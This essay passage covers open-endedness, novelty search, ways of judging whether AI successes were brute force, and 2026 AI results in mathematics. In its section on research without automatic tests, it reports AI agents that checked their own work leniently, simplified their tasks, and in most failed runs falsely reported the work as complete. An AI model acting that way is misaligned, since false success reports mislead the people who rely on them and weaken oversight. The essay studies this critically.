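$$V=E\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right)\le 1,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step *i* and *E* is the average over chance events. They accept that such a definition suits board games. They argue that it fails in natural environments, which differ from games in three ways:

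- The variables needed to describe them change, as when a child learns to swim.
- Longer observation doesn't reveal stable frequencies. Children in a playground form patterns that can change at any time, for any number of reasons.
- The parts behave differently when the surroundings change.

Past rewards from such an environment are therefore never representative of future ones, so a program can't learn from them. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that with present mathematics, nobody can build a machine even as intelligent as an insect.

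Much of this fits a restaurant, where a new road or a rival across the street can make last year's records useless. But the conclusion requires an agent's model to be nearly exact and stay that way. Landgrebe and Smith mention that long-range weather forecasts are never accurate, yet people still plan tomorrow around a forecast and check again the next day. Suppose a restaurant's plan has a 5% chance of becoming obsolete each month. A plan fixed at the opening has only about a 5% chance of still being valid after five years, but an owner who revises the plan every month will rarely follow an outdated one for long.

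Landgrebe and Smith also argued that recorded conversations can never be adequate training data because people are complex systems. They concluded that an agent that could respond spontaneously for long periods, as people do, was "unreachable". That prediction has failed, since language models trained on recorded text now hold long conversations about almost anything. The records didn't have to be representative in their sense, as long as they contained enough regularities that carried over to new conversations.

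Their objection to a fixed score holds up better. An owner who wants full tables in spring may want free evenings by winter, and a search that keeps maximising full tables will then keep improving at something the owner no longer wants.

### When a rising score leads to a dead end

A milder objection is that a space exists, but defining a useful one is the hard part. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) hold this view in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, though they are optimistic about the field. They describe its main challenge as structuring the space so that a search regularly finds things that are new and interesting to people.

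A sensible-looking score may not help a search. In a deceptive problem, scores rise on the way to a dead end, while the route to the solution passes through candidates that score badly. For example, someone in a maze who always walks towards the exit can end up in a blind alley beside the exit.

In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published an experiment with simulated robots in mazes of this kind. Small neural networks steered the robots, and an evolutionary program copied and altered the networks that scored best. In one version, a robot's score depended on how close it finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, the exit didn't affect the score at all. A robot scored well if it finished far from where earlier robots had finished:

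$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where *x* is the robot's final position and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the *k* nearest final positions of other robots. The program compared robots with the current population and with an archive of earlier finds. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit, with the average number of robots tried where both methods were reliable enough to compare.

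| Maze | Score for closeness to the exit | Score for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 of 40 runs (56,334 robots) | 40 of 40 runs (18,274 robots) | 21 of 40 runs |
| Harder | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Harder, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs | – |

In the harder maze, selecting robots by their closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search worked because the walls limited where a robot could finish. Once robots had explored the blind alleys, the only new places to finish were further along the right path. Without the outer walls, a robot could finish somewhere new every time by wandering into empty space, without learning the maze.

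A more detailed description of behaviour did no harm by itself, since novelty search still solved the enclosed maze when Lehman and Stanley compared 200 points along each robot's route instead of only the last. The number of easy but irrelevant ways to be different seems to matter more. Cuccu and Gomez found that selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over an ordinary score on a task with a much larger space of solutions. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) describes the same weakness in spaces that are vast or include features unrelated to the task, and addresses it by combining novelty with a task score. Text is an extreme case, because a monkey rewarded for every page unlike the earlier ones would be rewarded for almost any page of gibberish.

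Somebody also has to decide which behaviours count as different. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that people choose how novelty search describes behaviour, so their beliefs affect what it finds. Lehman and Stanley compared robots' final positions. If they had counted left turns instead, a robot could have kept scoring well by spinning on the spot.

People can also make the judgements directly. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, and one line of descent led to a skull. Stanley's group then tried to evolve such pictures with a program that rewarded resemblance to the target, but the results were still poor after 30,000 generations. The pictures that had led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and visitors had kept them because they found them interesting for other reasons.

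### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues offer a definition of open-endedness that doesn't mention a goal. It applies to a system that produces things, such as an evolving population or a research community, and not to the environment around it. An observer sees the things one after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting thing number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is novel if for every *t* and every later *T* there is some $T'>T$ with

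$$E[\ell(t,T')]>E[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that something harder to predict always lies ahead. It is learnable if

$$E[\ell(t',T)]<E[\ell(t,T)]\quad\text{whenever } t<t'<T,$$

so that having seen more always helps. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if it is both.

The typing monkeys fail this test. An observer soon learns that every key is equally likely, and after that no page is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails because, although it is always surprising, watching earlier channels doesn't help an observer predict later ones. Whether a system passes also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from it, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft may find nothing new in it.

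Under this definition, the observer judges what is interesting or worth making by choosing which features to predict. By this standard, AlphaGo was open-ended for human players during training because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, but it produced nothing outside Go.

### Systems that set their own tasks

POET, a program from 2019, generated its own problems by repeatedly altering the simulated terrains that its agents had to cross. It looked for terrains that were challenging and that separated good agents from bad ones, and sometimes moved an agent to a terrain where another had trained. Some agents eventually crossed terrains that agents couldn't learn to cross through direct training. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, trained on tasks from a space of 25 billion variants, with priority given to those it could learn the most from.

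AdA and POET both worked within a fixed set of possibilities. AdA's progress began to level off after about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow. Roli and colleagues report that digital organisms in simulations of evolution also become more complex up to a point and then stop. They take this as evidence that programs can't innovate, but it is equally good evidence that those particular worlds were too small.

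Voyager, also from 2023, played the video game Minecraft and used a language model to propose each new task. It wrote code for each skill and saved the working code in a library for reuse. The language model's training on human writing guided the choice of what was worth trying next, whereas POET and AdA relied on rules that researchers wrote.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that forms mathematical concepts, makes conjectures and tries to prove or disprove them, and learns its own rule for choosing which concepts to develop. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that people still chose the criterion for judging that rule, which was how well it helped the system produce concepts.

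The island agents of 2026 had no component for generating tasks but still found things to do, and what they learned was useful later. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of 13 newcomers. Building more than two required extra blocks, which an agent could make by throwing the rock hard enough. But the agents had to act as their own verifiers, and some recorded false beliefs. One had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after Cloos and colleagues deleted the note.

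If language models are used to judge what is interesting, it matters how closely their ratings match people's judgments. Gangloff compared a language model's ratings with the choices of contributors to Mathlib, the Lean library, who had marked some theorems as main results. Given a marked and an unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the model rated the marked one higher 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A formula using simple features, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement, scored 78%, and combining it with the model's ratings gave 81%.

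The model did worse at finer choices. It picked the real theorem out of a group of close variants 45% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. With definitions, it ranked the marked one higher only 55% of the time, and the amount of later work that used a definition was a better guide. This weakness is important for open-ended search because new definitions give mathematicians new things to state theorems about. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use. The main tests used a model from 2024, so current models may do better.

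### Research without an automatic test

AI systems now do very well at research when someone has already chosen the problem and how to score solutions. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that beat the best published results on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used eight AI research tasks to test the ability to design experiments and learn from their outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts.

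Choosing a problem is a separate skill from solving it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Judging a question or an idea in advance is hard for people too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of such tests, describes an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. After experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the human projects.

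*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a computing budget to write whole papers on the same open problems as two human teams. The agent completed a lot of engineering, but the researchers who wrote the human papers gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that after a few signals inside a model had proved useless, the agent concluded that no useful signal existed, which a few failed attempts can't establish. Two papers are a small sample, and people may judge work on their own problem harshly, but a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures.

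The difficulty remains even when people supply the idea. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers, and AI agents tried to carry them out. The results were unreliable and incomplete. The agents checked their work too leniently, seldom went back to try another approach, and reduced the task to something easier. Longer runs didn't necessarily produce better papers, which is what one would expect if the verifier is the weak part.

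An agent's report of success is a poor substitute for a test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of ten models in the coding tool Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Used as a test, that message has a false-positive rate of about 76%. If agents succeeded in 10% of runs and reported every success, only 13% of their reports of success would be true.

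Outside reviewers may also set a low bar. Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, produced a manuscript that passed the first round of review at a workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so passing review there doesn't establish that the idea was good.

In the largest trial so far, people chose the topics, and AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the trial, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, and almost a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory announced corrections to their own findings before publishing them. The agents overall had few new ideas. Most of the experiments used language models small enough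 for other agents to rerun the work, which can't be done with a restaurant or a six-year field study.

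## Deciding whether a success was brute force

A finished proof or paper doesn't show how much trial and error went into it. Someone who hears that an AI system has solved a famous problem may wonder whether it worked out the answer or just tried enough possibilities. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the Logic Theorist's creators, offered a way to tell the difference in their 1975 Turing Award lecture.

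### The search that intelligence avoids

Newell and Simon argued in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that all problem solving involves some search, so finding search in a system doesn't show that the system is stupid. Its intelligence shows in how much search it avoids, compared with what an ignorant searcher would need, rather than in how much search it does.

One of their examples is solving the equation 7*X* + 3 = 4*X* + 18. Someone who tries the whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 in random order will need about 1,000 guesses on average to find that *X* is 5. A pupil who uses information about equations can subtract 4*X* from both sides, subtract 3, and divide by 3 to find the answer without any wrong guesses.

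We can express the saving in bits, as with the typists who knew English:

$$A=\log_2\frac{T_{\text{blind}}}{T},$$

where *T* is the number of candidates that the system tried and $T_{\text{blind}}$ is the number that a blind search would need. The pupil saves about 10 bits, and the thief who listens to the clicks of Simon's safe saves about 56. The figure depends on the choice of blind search, however. If the guesser tries only the numbers from −10 to 10, the pupil saves just 3.5 bits.

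Newell and Simon reported that chess programs often examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined over a hundred. If both find the same move, the grandmaster has saved about 13 bits more. Newell and Simon also thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. Deep Blue later won with an enormous search, though it also relied on a lot of chess knowledge. A player can therefore be strong without being intelligent in Newell and Simon's sense, which requires economical search.

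### Four tests

Their view suggests four tests for a system that has solved a problem:

1. Allow only one attempt. A system that usually succeeds the first time doesn't depend on repetition. But a single attempt can contain a search, as when a reasoning model drops several approaches before it answers, so the length of the attempt matters as well.

2. Replace the generator with a random one, and keep the same verifier and budget. If random candidates do nearly as well, the generator contributed little. In the ARC-AGI-3 preview, random play completed one more hidden level than an agent built on GPT-4.1.

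3. Count the candidates per success, including those spent on problems that the system failed to solve. Then compare the total with what a blind search would need.

4. Try a new kind of problem. A system that has memorised an answer will pass the first three tests. The Brute's high scores on Atari games, for example, disappeared once the games stopped repeating themselves exactly.

Three thieves with Simon's safe show why a single test can mislead:

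| | Tries every combination | Has read the combination in a notebook | Listens for clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Random dialling instead | Takes about twice as long | Almost never succeeds in one try | Almost never succeeds in 500 tries |
| Average attempts per success | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 | About 500 |
| A different safe that clicks | Takes just as long | Fails | Succeeds after about 500 |

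The notebook reader does best until the safe changes. The listener fails the first test but is the only one with a practical method for opening other safes.

### The first ARC benchmark

François Chollet published the first ARC benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver must draw a line between single blue squares and colour every rectangle blue if the line crosses it. Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule so that memorised answers wouldn't help.

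Some early successes on the ARC-AGI puzzles came from plain enumeration. Programmers wrote a list of basic operations, such as rotating the grid or filling an enclosed area, and a computer tried combinations until one worked on all the example pairs. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that brute force, with no AI, can solve at least 50% of the puzzles, and that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

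This method fails the first and third tests, and choosing at random from the same operations would do about as well. Generating random computer code would do far worse, because the list of operations contains the programmers' knowledge. The search can never solve a puzzle that needs an operation missing from the list.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt replaced the enumeration with a language model. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and a computer checked them against the example pairs. This method solved 43% of the puzzles, whereas GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles in ARC Prize's standard test. If only one of 100 million enumerated programs is right, 2,048 random picks will include it about 0.002% of the time, so the method's success depended heavily on GPT-4o's knowledge.

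ARC Prize took a stricter view, arguing that a system which finds the right answer only after 100 guesses isn't really intelligent, since people consider just a handful of possibilities. It also noted that Greenblatt's score rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, as scores do in brute-force searches. That resemblance is weak evidence, because coverage rises slowly for any generator, informed or blind, if the problems vary widely in difficulty. The comparison with people is stronger evidence. Relative to a search of 100 million programs, Greenblatt's method saved about 16 bits, while someone who needs only four guesses saves about 25.

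OpenAI's o3 did much better in December 2024. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the cost of its cheaper setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles. The other setting used about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI didn't publish the cost of that setting, so the last row of the table is an estimate that scales the price in proportion to the computing used. The scores may not all come from the same set of puzzles.

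| Method | Score | Search per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard test | 9% | One answer |
| GPT-4o, Greenblatt's method | 43% | 2,048 programs |
| Enumeration without AI | At least 50% | Over 100 million programs to beat the benchmark |
| o3, cheaper setting | 82.8% | About $17 |
| o3, 172 times the computing | 91.5% | About $2,900 |

On these figures, the cheaper setting solved about 331 puzzles at $20 each, and the larger one solved about 35 more at roughly $33,000 per additional puzzle. Only the last few points of o3's score therefore depended on the huge budget.

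Chollet described o3 as "deep learning-guided program search". He suspected that it searched through possible chains of thought, guided by a learned evaluator, but OpenAI hadn't published the method. He also expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark, where a smart person would score over 95%. If he was right, o3 would do badly on the fourth test. Newer models have since done well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

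### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Among the AI results of 2026, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest to explain by luck or a favourable choice of problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. It was therefore not picked afterwards from the problems AI happened to solve. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035.

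The second test is whether the proof was beyond the reach of a blind search. The first version had 17 million lines, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records checks of a 76,000-line version posted five days later. Other proofs must exist, so a random line only has to be acceptable, not identical to the one in this proof. If a search could make $10^{40}$ attempts at the shorter version, it would need about a 99.88% chance of an acceptable choice at every line to expect even one success. Random lines of Lean are acceptable far less often than that, so the proof passes easily.

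People who say that no blind search could have found such a proof are therefore right. But hardly anyone claims that Claude typed at random, and even a search that wasn't random might have covered anywhere from ten promising approaches to ten million.

The first test gives a clearer answer, because the proof didn't come from one attempt. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta Magazine described months of repeated work by an expert and Claude together. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from October 6, when OpenAI released a related result, to November 16. Alpöge says he first guided the work to a situation resembling a simpler problem, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

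Alpöge's guidance matters because Lean doesn't measure how promising an unfinished proof is. Someone has to decide which unfinished ideas to pursue, and for at least part of the work that was a specialist who had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. The search succeeded with a mathematician and an AI system working together, so the result doesn't show what either would have achieved alone.

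The third test can't be done at present. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used. Given the odds above, more failed attempts wouldn't make the work blind search. But their number would affect whether other groups could afford similar work, and would help show whether Claude's ideas are better than a mathematician's or only much cheaper to test.

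A proper one-attempt test would give the problem to the same model without Alpöge's help. Anthropic could still do this with a version trained before the announcement. Future models will probably learn about the proof in training, so their success would show little.

### Curves with many points

The search for elliptic curves of high rank was closer to brute force. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. One solution is $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The line that touches the curve there meets it again at another fractional solution, $x = 129/100$, $y = 383/1000$. Drawing more lines this way produces all the other fractional solutions from the first one, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 needs 32 independent starting points.

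Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reported that Claude had found curves of rank 30 and 31, and that mathematicians had taken 18 years to make their last advance before AI joined the search. Claude beat the human record within days (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*). In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32.

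The two large coefficients in that curve's equation have 71 and 106 digits, so there are about $10^{177}$ pairs of numbers of that size, far too many to search through. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* traces the approach behind the new records to a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Such searches start with a family of curves all constructed to have many independent points. A computer then goes through the family and uses a quick calculation to pick out members that are likely to have even more.

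Going through the family takes many attempts, so the search fails the first test. But a random choice of curves would also fail, because nearly all the saving comes from Elkies's idea. The search also does poorly on the fourth test, since it was designed for these curves and can't do much else. Claude's speed is still impressive, but it used a human insight to search faster. In its headline, Quanta said the race shows AI's current limits.

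*Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists 32 points, and anyone with suitable software can confirm that they lie on the curve and are independent. Because a success is so easy to recognize reliably, a large search is a sensible method here.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all of them came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give further details:

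- OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so it had results to release on 9% of them.
- It counted 63% of the 372 as complete solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.
- Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.
- A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42% of the results. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.
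- OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

The results look strong on the fourth test because they come from most broad areas of mathematics. They also look strong on the first, but "a single prompt" doesn't rule out that OpenAI could have run the same prompt several times on each problem and released only the best outcome. If it made one attempt at each of 4,000 problems, the success rate per attempt was about 9%. If it made 100 attempts at each and every problem was equally hard, a success rate of 0.1% per attempt would have produced about the same number of results. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of its model's attempts at those ten.

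If the unsolved problems took as much computing as the solved ones, each released result really cost between $1,100 and $11,000. A similar doubt applies to ten earlier results OpenAI published in August. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens "needed to find solutions" would cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They gave five AI systems $300 per problem on their benchmark of 68 Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. That comes to as much as $10,000 per solution, although an early version of the same model had produced the ten August results. The Erdős problems may have been harder, but choosing them in advance also meant that the failures were counted.

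To settle whether the October results came from brute force, OpenAI would need to publish the list of problems it posed, the number of runs on each, and the amount of computing used on the failures. Anyone could then calculate the success rate of a single attempt. The largest results need separate figures. One proves part of what the Riemann hypothesis implies, and Leech and colleagues infer from OpenAI's remarks that it took far more than three hours of computing.

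### Are the results mostly counterexamples?

If AI succeeded in mathematics mainly by trying huge numbers of objects, it should do best at finding counterexamples. A single object, which is often easy to check, can disprove a conjecture about infinitely many cases, while a proof has to cover all of them.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested this in December 2026 by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

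These counts are good evidence against the idea that AI is only a fast finder of counterexamples. They don't measure how much search went into the proofs, because a system can write a thousand attempted proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts. A counterexample can also be found without brute force, as when a mathematician works out what it would have to look like and then constructs it directly.

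### Knowing the whole literature

Another explanation for the results is that the models can draw on far more mathematics than any person can. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, accepts that AI now solves major problems, some from a single prompt, but thinks a key reason is that the models have absorbed all past work in the subject. The Riemann proof fits this account, since it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites.

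Using knowledge to avoid search is what intelligence does, by Newell and Simon's measure. They predicted that a system would need very large stores of information to match human experts. Knowledge counts against a system only if the system has simply remembered the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases from copying a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that counts as real research. Even on their benchmark, it can be hard to judge where a particular solution falls in this range.

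The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his own work in two of the October results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model had used the trick, and two papers that developed it, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. He also repeated the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that is fair, reusing an old idea in an unexpected place doesn't by itself make a machine's solution uncreative.

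In September, two months before the Riemann proof, Goldberg doubted that AI could supply the key new ideas that mathematics will eventually need. Alpöge credits Claude with a step in the argument that he thinks will astonish other mathematicians, but they will need time to work out how much of the proof is new.

### Whether anyone understands the proof

Philosophers and mathematicians have also objected that a proof nobody understands is a lesser achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians need proofs they can share and understand. A reader can in principle work through an ordinary proof and see why the theorem is true without trusting anyone else, whereas a reader faced with 17 million lines of Lean has to trust the software and learns very little.

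Goldberg compares a Lean proof to directions for a walk that describe every movement of each foot. Someone who follows them will arrive but won't know the way. She makes a similar complaint about the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an 1884 claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample he had found with Claude. It is only a few lines long and anyone can check it, but Goldberg thinks it doesn't really teach mathematicians anything.

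This objection is about the value of a proof, and it doesn't show that the proof is wrong or that a machine found it by brute force. Correctness, the way a result was found, and human understanding can come apart:

| Result | Correct? | Search avoided | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ARC program found by enumeration | It fits the examples but may fail on the new grid | Little, apart from what the hand-made operations save | Yes, it is a short list of operations |
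| The Jacobian counterexample | Yes | Depends on how many candidates Claude tried | People can check it but don't know why it exists |
| The record elliptic curve | Yes, its rank is at least 32 | A great deal, thanks to the choice of family | The method, yes |
| The Riemann proof | Yes | Nearly all of a blind search | Only partly so far |

De Toffoli and Duede's own description of human proofs supports the other side on correctness. They acknowledge that such proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, and that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields. A proof accepted by several independent checkers is more reliable than a human proof of this kind. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares the checked proof to a chess-playing neural network. Nobody can explain what the network's numbers mean, but people still accept that it wins.

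The critics have a stronger case on understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could use them to do many new things, some of them useful outside mathematics.

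Goldberg fears that there may soon be too few people to do that work. Young mathematicians learn and build careers by solving open problems, and AI may solve most of the suitable ones first. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned OpenAI's release, saying mathematicians hadn't asked for it. Aaronson wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to account, but he notes that the Association speaks only for its members and that many people mocked its statement.

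Two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that tries to present the argument in ordinary mathematical language. The guide still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove. The 76,000-line version of the proof is over 200 times shorter than the original, but a shorter formal proof can be just as hard to follow. It would be better evidence of understanding if a mathematician used one of the proof's ideas to solve a different problem without the AI's help.
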